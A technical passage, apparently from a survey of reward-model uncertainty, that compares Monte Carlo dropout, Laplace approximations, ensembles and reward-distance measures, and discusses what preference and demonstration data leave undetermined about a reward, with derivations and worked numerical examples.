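$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x)]=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,z_j(x)^2$$

When the input is a trajectory, the dropout mask has to stay the same for every frame. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 similar frames, and the reward for each has a standard deviation of 0.5 across masks. The return has a standard deviation of 500 if one mask is used throughout, but only about 16 if the mask changes at each frame, because the errors mostly cancel. The smaller figure doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward function, because each return adds up rewards from 1,000 different functions.

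The two trajectories in a comparison need to share a mask for the same reason. A reward function gives two identical clips the same return, but separate masks would usually give them different returns. In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues therefore drew one mask per training pair and applied it to all frames of both trajectories. To estimate the spread, they drew 50 masks on the last layer, with $p=0.5$.

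The language-model version in *RewardUQ* fine-tunes the language model itself on preferences, without a separate reward head. The reward is a multiple of the log-ratio between the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to an answer. A dropout layer sits just before the output layer, and both answers in a training pair use the same dropout mask.

### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training a network with dropout is already a form of approximate Bayesian inference. They considered a distribution $q$ over weights in which each unit's outgoing weights either keep their trained values or all become zero. The trained values that bring $q$ closest to the posterior are those that minimise the variational objective introduced earlier, which is the expected misfit to the data plus the KL divergence of $q$ from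 the prior.

Drawing a single random mask for each training example gives an estimate of the misfit, and this estimate is the ordinary dropout loss. A penalty on the squared weights approximates the KL term, and most training already includes this penalty as weight decay. A network trained with dropout and weight decay therefore needs no further training, and each mask is a draw from $q$. The posterior that $q$ approximates belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution over functions at each layer.

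They illustrated the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, using networks to extrapolate far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout confidently predicted a value that made no sense. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction made no sense either, but it came with a wide uncertainty band. The band's width depended heavily on the type of unit. For a network with tanh units, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the band visible.

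The argument shows that training finds a good member of the family $q$, but it gives little evidence about how good the family is. With $p$ fixed, training can change only the weights, so the random part of $q$ stays the same whatever the data.

### Why the spread does not shrink with data

Ian Osband made this objection in 2016, and he and colleagues later turned it into a short lemma. As with anchored ensembles, copying every example leaves the average training loss unchanged, so the spread stays the same. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies, but the spread also stays the same with fresh data.

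If a reward has a single weight $w$ and two options differ by one unit of the corresponding feature, the dropout mask makes their reward difference either 0 or $w/(1-p)$, with mean $w$ and variance $w^2p/(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ the variance is $w^2$.

Suppose the judge picks the option with more of the feature 80% of the time. When the mask drops the unit, the predicted probability is 50% whatever the weight. Training therefore fits the weight to the half of cases where the mask keeps the unit, and there the reward difference has to be $\log 4\approx1.39$ to predict 80%. This makes $w$ and the dropout standard deviation both about 0.69, whether the judge has chosen that option in 8 comparisons out of 10 or in 8,000 out of 10,000. Between those two sample sizes, the exact posterior's standard deviation under a flat prior would fall from 0.88 to 0.025. With a standard normal prior, the dropout standard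 deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.69, because the prior pulls the weight towards zero less strongly as data accumulate.

Adding units also shrinks the spread, even with no additional data. If $d$ units contribute equally to a reward, its standard deviation is a fraction $\sqrt{p/((1-p)d)}$ of its mean. At $p=0.5$ this is 12.5% for 64 units and about 4% for 512. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found that, on standard image datasets, the epistemic uncertainty from dropout collapsed in very large networks, sometimes even with little training data, although in theory it should grow. The effect of adding units may partly explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same happened with ensembles.

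A spread that never shrinks can lead to bad decisions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. Each time, it draws a dropout mask and takes the option that looks better under that mask. Some masks will always favour the worse option, so the agent never chooses it less than some minimum fraction of the time. An agent that sampled from a reasonable posterior would choose it less and less often. On their chain-shaped exploration task, dropout failed on long chains even after they tuned the dropout rate and how often it drew a new mask.

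Rescaling the dropout spread to match held-out data would fix its average size, but it wouldn't change which inputs get a large spread. The variance formula for a masked head shows that the variance is large when features with large weights are active. If the comparisons never varied some feature, weight decay pushes its weight towards zero, and dropout then assigns almost no uncertainty to that feature, even though the data contain no information about it.

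Dropout can also understate uncertainty about inputs that lie between two groups of training examples. Foong and colleagues (2019) proved that in simple cases, a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise) cannot fit both groups confidently and also be more uncertain between them. With dropout on the hidden units, each term $w_j^2z_j(x)^2$ in the variance formula is a convex function of the input, so their sum is too. Along a straight line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. Deeper networks can escape this limit, but dropout doesn't ensure that they do.

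### Learned dropout rates and the remaining objections

Learning the dropout rate $p$ from the data answers the objection that the spread never shrinks as the dataset grows. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, works through the case of linear regression. Random masks make the fit worse on every example, so the total loss they add grows with the dataset. The KL term contains an entropy bonus that favours $p=0.5$, but this bonus does not grow. With enough data the best $p$ is therefore zero, and the approximate posterior collapses to a point.

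Learning the dropout rate can also make the spread shrink much too fast. In the single-weight example with a standard normal prior, the same approximate objective gives a $p$ of about 0.21 after 10 comparisons and about $10^{-8}$ after 100. By then the spread is practically zero, while the posterior's standard deviation is still about 0.24. A real layer usually has one rate for many units, which multiplies the entropy bonus and delays the collapse, but also makes the timing depend on the size of the layer. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it comes to exact inference.

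The thesis reports mixed results from using the variational objective to choose the dropout rate. With some settings of the assumed noise level, dropout rates that scored better on the objective also gave better predictions on test data. With another setting, a rate of 0.5 scored better than no dropout but gave worse predictions. One explanation the thesis offers is that the dropout rate may be part of the model itself, in which case the objective is not a valid way to choose it.

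In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) raised a more basic criticism of the original argument, which Ghahramani had co-written. They showed that some versions of the theory use improper priors, which don't integrate to one and can leave the true posterior undefined. The variational objective can also be ill-defined. Dropout allows each weight only two values, zero or its trained value, so $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of points. A posterior with a smooth density gives any such set zero probability, so the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior is infinite.

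Gal and Ghahramani had avoided the infinity by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, and *Deep Insights* acknowledges that the bound diverges as the width goes to zero. Training the weights this way still works, because the diverging part does not depend on them, but the objective no longer reliably measures how close dropout is to the posterior. It seems best to treat Monte Carlo dropout as a heuristic and check its spread in each application. Brown and colleagues found that it worked only some of the time in Atari.

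### Deriving the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior at its peak. Write the log posterior, up to a constant, as

$$L(\theta)=\log P(D\mid\theta)+\log P(\theta)$$

and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that maximise it. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, the second term is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so ordinary training with weight decay finds $\hat\theta$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision.

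The slope of $L$ is zero at its maximum, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\hat\theta)-\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad H=-\nabla^2L(\hat\theta)$$

Exponentiating both sides turns the quadratic into a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the negative log posterior and measures its curvature. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights there, and stays near the prior's in directions where the loss is flat.

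For a whole language model, $H$ would have billions of rows and columns. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore computes $H$ exactly for only the final layer. The paper's reward model sits on top of a frozen language model and has about 512 weights in that layer. The calculation happens after training, so the training procedure doesn't change.

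### The Hessian for preference data

Let the reward be $r(x)=\theta^\top z(x)$, where $z(x)$ is the vector of features from the encoder. For comparison $i$, write $\Delta z_i$ for the features of the preferred option minus those of the other, and $\Delta r_i=\theta^\top\Delta z_i$ for the difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log s(\Delta r_i)$, where $s$ is the logistic function. Its first derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-(1-s(\Delta r_i))\,\Delta z_i$. Differentiating again and adding the prior gives

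$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s'(\Delta r_i)\,\Delta z_i\,\Delta z_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad s'(u)=s(u)\,(1-s(u))$$

The slope $s'$ weights each comparison by how informative it is. It equals 0.25 when the model gives the two options equal reward and falls to about 0.018 at a reward difference of 4, where the model assigns 98% probability to the higher-reward option being preferred.

The variance of a single reward, and of the difference between two, are then

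$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x)]=z^\top H^{-1}z,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[r(x)-r(x')]=(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')$$

The two variances can differ a lot. In language-model data, the judge usually compares two answers to the same prompt, so a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in every $\Delta z_i$. The data never determine the feature's weight, and uncertainty about that weight adds variance to the reward of every answer. Because the feature has no effect on which answer to a prompt is better, it drops out of the variance of the difference. The second formula is therefore the better one for choosing which pair to ask about.

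### A worked example

Suppose there are two features and 100 comparisons. In each comparison, the options differ by one unit in feature 1 and are equal in feature 2. Let $\lambda=1$. If the judge chose the option with the higher value of feature 1 half the time, the trained reward difference is 0 and the entry of $H$ for feature 1 is $100\times0.25+1=26$. The variance of feature 1's weight is then $1/26$, or about 0.038, while the weight of feature 2 keeps its prior variance of 1.

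If the trained difference is 4, the entry falls to $100\times0.0177+1\approx2.77$ and the variance rises to about 0.36. The same number of comparisons tells us less, because a weight of 4 and a weight of 5 both predict that the judge will nearly always agree. (Under a prior with $\lambda=1$, even 100 unanimous answers would take the difference only to about 3.4, with a variance of 0.24. Differences of 4 can arise when training used a weaker penalty and somebody chose $\lambda$ afterwards.)

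Some implementations drop the weights $s'$, as *RewardUQ* does, following earlier work on choosing which questions to ask. The weights change whenever $\theta$ changes, so keeping them means recomputing the whole sum each time, whereas the unweighted sum needs only one new term for each new comparison. Without the weights, the entry in the example becomes $100+1$ and the variance about 0.01, regardless of the judge's answers.

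| Variance of a weight | Difference of 0 | Difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, Laplace | 0.038 | 0.36 |
| Feature 1, Laplace without $s'$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Feature 2, Laplace | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1, dropout with $p=0.5$ | 0 | 16 |
| Feature 2, dropout with $p=0.5$ | 0 | 0 |

For the dropout rows, we assume that weight decay has driven the weight of feature 2 to zero. Dropout then gives no spread to feature 2, which nobody has tested. It also gives no spread to feature 1 when the judge is evenly divided, and a very large spread when the trained weight of feature 1 is large.

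Dropping $s'$ makes the variance about four times too small when the model predicts even odds and about 36 times too small at a difference of 4, so no single rescaling can correct both. Without $s'$, the spread doesn't depend on the labels and only measures how thoroughly the comparisons cover each direction in feature space. That may be good enough for choosing new questions, but it is a poor guide to the size of an uncertain reward, especially where the model is confident.

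### How accurate the Gaussian is

A linear head on a frozen encoder has only one best set of weights because its log posterior is strictly concave. In the Hessian of the negative log posterior, the terms $s'(\Delta r_i)\,\Delta z_i\Delta z_i^\top$ never contribute negative curvature, and the prior adds $\lambda$ in every direction. If training converges, the spread therefore contains no training noise from the head.

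Even a posterior with a single peak may not look Gaussian. For the one-comparison example used earlier for ensembles, with a standard normal prior, the Laplace approximation is excellent. It gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.81, against exact values of 0.41 and 0.83. It gets worse when the prior is weak and the judge always favours the same side. With ten such comparisons and a prior variance of 100, the peak is at about 5.2 and the curvature there gives a standard deviation of about 4, so the approximation gives a 10% chance that the weight is negative. Under the exact posterior, that chance is about 0.002%. The exact mean is close to 10, because very large weights also fit unanimous answers and only the weak prior makes them less probable.

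The results above are for preferences. With demonstrations, the log-likelihood isn't guaranteed to be concave, even with a linear head. Under Boltzmann rationality, it depends on optimal Q-values, each of which is a maximum over policies, and the slope of a Q-value jumps where a different policy becomes the best one. The log-likelihood can then have several peaks, and its curvature at a given point may be a poor guide to its shape once the best policy changes.

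### What freezing the encoder leaves out

Like Bayesian REX, the last-layer Laplace approximation treats $z(x)$ as known and can't recover information the encoder has dropped. If two answers have the same features, the variance of their reward difference is exactly zero. Each new comparison also adds to $H$, so the spread narrows as data accumulate even when the encoder misses something important.

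An unfamiliar input gets a large variance only if its feature vector is unusually large or points in a direction that the comparisons did not cover. Retraining the encoder from another seed could change the features, $H$ and the spread, and the last-layer calculation does not account for this.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods with ensembles in terms of modes, the separate peaks of the posterior over all the weights. Dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation both describe the neighbourhood of one mode, while a deep ensemble covers several modes but puts only one point on each. Fitting a Gaussian around each ensemble member combines the two approaches.

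### Laplace over low-rank adapters

With low-rank adapters, a Laplace approximation can include some uncertainty about the encoder. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) describes Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model with adapters as usual and then fits a Gaussian over all the adapter weights. On a model with 7 billion parameters, adapters of rank 8 had about 6 million weights.

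The problem is no longer concave, because the adapters change the features and each adapter is a product of two matrices. The exact Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Yang and colleagues replace it with the Fisher information, which can't be negative because it is an average of squared gradients.

The other difficulty is size, since a full matrix for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries. The method ignores the interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter matrix that links 4,096 dimensions to 8, one factor is only 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the original weight matrix that adapters were meant to avoid training. The method therefore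 stores a low-rank version of the large factor and builds it up step by step, without forming the full factor.

To make predictions they do not usually run the network with randomly drawn weights. They use a linear approximation around the trained weights:

$$r_\theta(x)\approx r_{\hat\theta}(x)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad \mathrm{Var}[r(x)]=g(x)^\top H^{-1}g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. Earlier studies commonly found that using this formula gives better predictions than sampling weights, probably because the Gaussian is accurate only near $\hat\theta$, and a random draw of millions of weights can land where the real network predicts poorly. For a linear head, $g(x)$ is $z(x)$ and the formula reduces to $z^\top H^{-1}z$.

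Yang and colleagues tested the method on six reasoning tasks with true/false or multiple-choice answers, where it considerably improved the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), many of the same researchers applied it to a reward model trained on preferences and used the spread to make best-of-$n$ selection (keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers) more cautious.

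That paper also combines Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. It treats the members' rewards as independent and computes the variance of their average, which is the sum of the members' variances divided by the square of the number of members. If five members each have a variance of 1, and the variance between their mean rewards is also 1, this formula gives 0.2. If each member instead represents a different reward function that might be the true one, the total variance is the average variance within members plus the variance between them, which is 2 in this example. The second calculation fits the idea of a surrogate posterior better, because disagreement between members should increase the spread.

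Laplace-LoRA lets the features vary, but only near one trained network and only in ways the adapters can express. It cannot represent a second network that fits the same preferences with quite different features.

### Choosing the prior precision

The prior precision matters most where there are no data. In the worked example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the variance of the untested feature from 1 to 100, while the variance of the tested one barely changes, from 0.038 to 0.040. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore largely determines the spread for unfamiliar inputs.

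Yang and colleagues choose it by maximising an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

$$P(D)\approx P(D\mid\hat\theta)\,P(\hat\theta)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,\lvert H\rvert^{-1/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. A small $\lambda$ spreads the prior over many large weights that fit badly, and a large $\lambda$ makes the trained weights themselves improbable. The best value lies in between and needs no held-out data, which is useful when labels are scarce. In effect, the method looks at the size of the weights that the data do determine and assumes that the others are of similar size. For a reward model this is a guess, and the quality nobody has asked the judge about may matter more than the ones they have.

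The alternative is to tune $\lambda$ on held-out comparisons, as *RewardUQ* does. But held-out data usually resemble the training data, so they contain little evidence about the directions in which $\lambda$ has the most effect.

A scaling mistake can also make $\lambda$ wrong. The formulas in *RewardUQ* find $\hat\theta$ by minimising the average loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, but compute $H$ from the sum of the losses plus $\lambda I$. Multiplying the training objective by $n$ shows that it corresponds to a prior precision of $n\lambda$, so the mean and the covariance come from different priors. With the roughly 62,000 comparisons in one of the paper's datasets, the standard deviation in an untested direction is about 250 times larger than the training penalty implies. Tuning can hide the mismatch for one dataset, but the setting won't carry over to a dataset of another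 size.

### Storage and prediction costs compared with ensembles

The table gives rough costs for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, 4,096 features and, where relevant, 6 million adapter weights.

| Method | Extra numbers to store | Work for each scored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 28 billion | Five full passes |
| Five sets of adapters | 24 million | Five full passes |
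| Five linear heads on one encoder | 16,000 | One pass |
| Dropout on a linear head | None | One pass |
| Dropout throughout the network | None | One full pass per mask |
| Last-layer Laplace | 17 million | One pass and 17 million multiplications |
| Laplace-LoRA | Low-rank factors for each adapter | One pass forwards, one backwards, and small matrix products |

The last-layer Laplace approximation adds very few multiplications compared with the pass through the encoder, which needs about 7 billion per token. For a head with 512 weights, as in the model Cercola and colleagues used, the approximation requires storing only about 262,000 numbers.

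Gal and Ghahramani point out that dropout's repeated passes can run in parallel and take no longer than one pass, though this doesn't reduce the total computation. The dropout version in *RewardUQ* needs only one pass through the encoder, but it has to rerun the language model's large output layer for every mask. *RewardUQ* therefore limits dropout to the same model sizes as the ensembles of adapters.

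Laplace methods take more computation as labels arrive, because computing $H$ requires a full pass over the dataset, which grows with every round of questions. With a frozen encoder, one can store the features instead of rerunning the language model, but any change to the encoder makes the stored features and the old $H$ obsolete.

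## When spread measures ambiguity and when it measures training noise

Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations all measure how much the predicted reward varies. Some of that variation doesn't affect behaviour, because two networks can assign very different rewards and still lead to the same action in every situation. Once that part is removed, we can ask whether the rest reflects what the data leave undetermined or only noise from training.

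### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same. One can multiply the reward by a positive number or add a constant. One can also add potential-based shaping, which gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

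$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. When one adds up the discounted rewards along a route, the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the route never ends, or ends in a state with potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and this is the same for every route from the starting state $s_0$. Any other added term can change the best policy in some environment.

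For example, take a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, where the task ends at C and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Network 1 rewards only arrival at C. Network 2 equals network 1 plus shaping with a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, so it also rewards moving from A to B.

| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 10 | 5 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 |

Both networks give a return of 9 for walking from A to C, and they agree on the best move everywhere. Yet the standard deviation of their rewards for the last step is about 3.5.

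Adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it is harmless only under certain conditions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that adding a constant $c$ to every step is a form of shaping, with potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. This holds if the task never ends, but if the agent can make an episode longer or shorter, the constant can change which policy is best. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy survives for about 100,000 steps, so an extra 0.01 per step would add about 1,000 points to its undiscounted return.

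Scaling the learned reward is harmless if the policy maximises nothing else. In T-REX, however, Brown and colleagues added a fixed penalty for large motor commands to the learned reward, so the scale of the reward determined how much the penalty mattered. Training a language model on a learned reward usually involves a penalty for drifting from the original model, and doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

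### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between rewards even unlimited data could not resolve. In the table, "redistribution" means moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

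| Unlimited data | Differences that remain |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person with known $\beta$ | Shaping, redistribution, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Demonstrations of optimal behaviour | Roughly, any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
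| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same differences as with noise, and positive scaling |

Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than noise-free ones because the error rate depends on how much the two returns differ. If $\beta$ is 1 and the judge picks the better option 73% of the time, the returns differ by 1. This depends on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right. The result for fragments also assumes that the judge compares fragments of every length. Christiano and colleagues showed judges short clips, and when two clips have the same number of steps, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out, so the labels can't determine it.

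Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted the remaining freedom for a demonstrator who acts somewhat randomly. With $n$ states and $k$ actions the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The demonstrator's policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. On a grid of nine squares with four actions, perfect knowledge of the policy therefore supplies 27 of the 36 numbers. The nine that remain correspond to the long-term values of the squares. For any choice of values $v$, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy $\pi$:

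$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely on steps that the demonstrator's policy has no chance of taking.

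An exact posterior over rewards from demonstrations would therefore stay wide however many demonstrations there were. Much of that width would make no difference to behaviour in the same environment, but it might in another. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the user's least favourite. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. If the data leave redistribution open, the learned reward can have any average value wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities. So whether a spread is harmless depends on the situations in which the policy will act.

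### Removing the harmless part of the spread

The judge compares only answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to a language model's rewards for each prompt without changing any comparison. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that this makes the median and the minimum of an ensemble meaningless. If one network's rewards for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', the minimum is always that network's reward, and the ensemble behaves like a single model.

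Offsets also hide real disagreement. Suppose the networks' offsets for a prompt have a standard deviation of 7, and their independent disagreements about two answers have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The total spreads are 7.1 and 7.6. A rule that subtracts the spread from the reward would penalise the second answer only 0.5 more than the first, when the difference should be 2.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preferences with the same settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Scores for a single answer can't show how much of this variation would cancel when two answers are compared. Their mathematical model assumes that errors on different answers are independent. If the ten models differed only by a constant added to all of each model's scores,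 and that constant had variance 1 across models, this assumption would give the difference between two answers' scores a variance of 2, but the true variance would be 0.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offsets with the centring penalty that *RewardUQ* also uses. This penalty pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. It acts only on training pairs, so networks may still have different offsets on a new prompt. It is safer to subtract each network's average reward over several answers to the prompt, or its reward for one reference answer, before computing the spread.

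Dividing each network's output by its standard deviation, as in T-REX, removes differences in scale and stops the network with the largest rewards from dominating the average. But it also discards how confident each network is. If one network's outputs are a multiple of another's, the two look identical after normalisation, even if one predicts that the judge will agree 73% of the time and the other 98%. The normalised outputs are fine for deciding which option is better, but not for deciding how informative another label would be.

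For trajectories, one can compare returns from a common starting state, or measure regret, which is the return lost under one network's reward by following the policy that is optimal under another's. Regret is zero in the corridor. Computing it usually requires training a policy for each network. An exception is choosing the best of several answers from a language model, where one can take the answer each network scores highest and measure how far it falls below the top score under each of the other networks.

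Reward distances try to avoid the policy training. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward for jumping from $s$ to a random state with a random action, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of steps, which removes scale, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. A small distance guarantees low regret if that set covers the steps the two policies take.

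Most pairs of random states are not possible transitions, which is a problem when EPIC compares learned rewards. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of squares but fewer than 400 moves between neighbours (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*). *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC then evaluates a network outside its training distribution, where its rewards are inaccurate. Applied to an ensemble, EPIC could mostly measure disagreement about impossible moves.

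*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment's real transitions instead. One of its methods fixes a policy, computes each state's value $V$ under it, and replaces each reward $R$ with the average of $R-V(s)+\gamma V(s')$ over next states. In the corridor, if the fixed policy walks straight to C, both networks give 0 for each step towards C and −1.9 for the step back. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

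Estimating such a distance from samples adds noise of its own. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The distance to the opposite reward was 1.71. Anyone using these distances to measure an ensemble's spread should first measure the distance between one member and a shaped copy of it. This shows how much of the measured spread could be estimation error.

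### An example with one untested feature

Suppose the reward is $r=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with an independent prior $N(0,1)$ on each weight. A judge makes 100 comparisons. In each one, the options differ by one unit in feature 1 and have the same value of feature 2, and 80 times out of 100 the judge picks the option with more of feature 1. Writing $s$ for the logistic function, the posterior is

$$p(w_1,w_2\mid D)\propto\left[s(w_1)^{80}\,(1-s(w_1))^{20}\,p(w_1)\right]p(w_2)$$

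The data appear only in the first factor. The posterior for $w_1$ has a mean of about 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.24, while $w_2$ keeps its prior.

This uncertainty matters when someone must choose between one extra unit of feature 1 and two extra units of feature 2. The posterior gives a 26% chance that the second option is better, while a surrogate with a mean of zero and no spread on $w_2$ gives almost no chance.

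The table shows the standard deviation that each method assigns to the two weights. Training runs to convergence, and any penalty a method uses matches the prior. The values in the last column do not depend on the number of comparisons.

| Method | $w_1$, 100 comparisons | $w_1$, 10,000 comparisons | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.24 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Seeds, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | Same as before training |
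| Seeds, weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap, weight decay | 0.23 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Random anchors | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| Bootstrap and random anchors | 0.23 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Laplace, $\lambda=1$ | 0.24 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Dropout, $p=0.5$, weight decay | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 |

Without weight decay, training never changes $w_2$, so each ensemble member keeps its own random starting value. With weight decay, $w_2$ ends at zero in every member, so the ensemble has no spread in $w_2$ even though the data contain no information about it. Resampling doesn't fix this, because feature 2 cancels in every resample. Anchors keep the prior on $w_2$ but capture almost none of the uncertainty about $w_1$, as in the linear-Gaussian case. The Laplace approximation is nearly exact here, although its variance of $1/\lambda$ for $w_2$ is right only if $\lambda$ is well chosen. Dropout's spread depends on the size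 of the trained weight, so it is too large for $w_1$ and zero for $w_2$.

The centring penalty can also shrink spread that reflects real ambiguity. Suppose feature 2 equals 1 in every answer the judge saw, and feature 1 equals 1 in one answer and 0 in the other. The sum of the two rewards is then $w_1+2w_2$, and the penalty pushes $w_2$ towards $-w_1/2$ in every network, although the labels contain no information about $w_2$. If the centring and anchor penalties have equal coefficients, the spread that anchoring gives $w_2$ shrinks to about a fifth. The penalty therefore removes most of the spread due to real ambiguity along with the harmless offset, whereas subtracting a reference reward at prediction time removes the offset without changing $w_2$.

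In real data an untested direction is more often a combination of features. If the longer answer is always the more accurate one, the comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on length and accuracy. Ensemble members trained without weight decay keep their initial differences in $w_1-w_2$. Weight decay makes the two weights equal in every member, so the ensemble has no spread in $w_1-w_2$. Dropout does give some spread in this case, because both weights are well above zero.

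### When starting weights can serve as a prior

In the example, training with different seeds and no weight decay gives the right answer for $w_2$ if the initial standard deviation is 1. So initialisation noise can stand in for a prior if training doesn't remove it and its size is sensible.

Whether the spread in an untested weight survives training can depend on details that few people would think of as modelling choices, such as how the software applies weight decay. Brown and colleagues trained the T-REX networks for 10,000 steps using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. If weight decay shrinks each weight directly, a setting of 0.01 would reduce an untested weight by just 1% over that time. If the software instead adds the penalty to the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient, so an untested weight moves about 0.0001 towards zero per step however weak the penalty is.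 A weight that starts at 0.5 would get close to zero after roughly 5,000 steps.

The size of the spread is also arbitrary, because people choose initial weights to keep training stable, not to describe what a judge might care about. A common rule sets the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt d$ for a layer with $d$ inputs, which is 0.016 for a head with 4,096 features. If the trained weights are around 1, this initial spread amounts to near certainty that any single untested feature is irrelevant. A head that starts at zero has no initial spread. Rescaling the spread afterwards would help with $w_2$, but it can't produce the missing uncertainty about $w_1$.

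### Splitting the variance between seeds and data

One way to find out where a spread comes from is to train several seeds on each of several datasets. For the reward of any input, the total variance then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{seed}}(r\mid D)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[r\mid D]\right)$$

The first term is the average variance between seeds on the same data. The second is the variance between datasets after averaging over seeds. With few seeds, the second term needs a correction. With five seeds, for example, the correction is to subtract a fifth of the seed variance, because the averages would have that much variance even if the choice of data had no effect.

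Jain and Bates found that the part due to seeds was larger than the part due to resampling in their classification tasks. The seed part can be real uncertainty rather than training noise, as it is for $w_2$ in the example. Without weight decay, all the variance of $w_2$ comes from seeds, and the data don't constrain $w_2$ at all. The resampling part measures how much the result would change with another dataset of the same kind, so it misses whatever every such dataset leaves undetermined.

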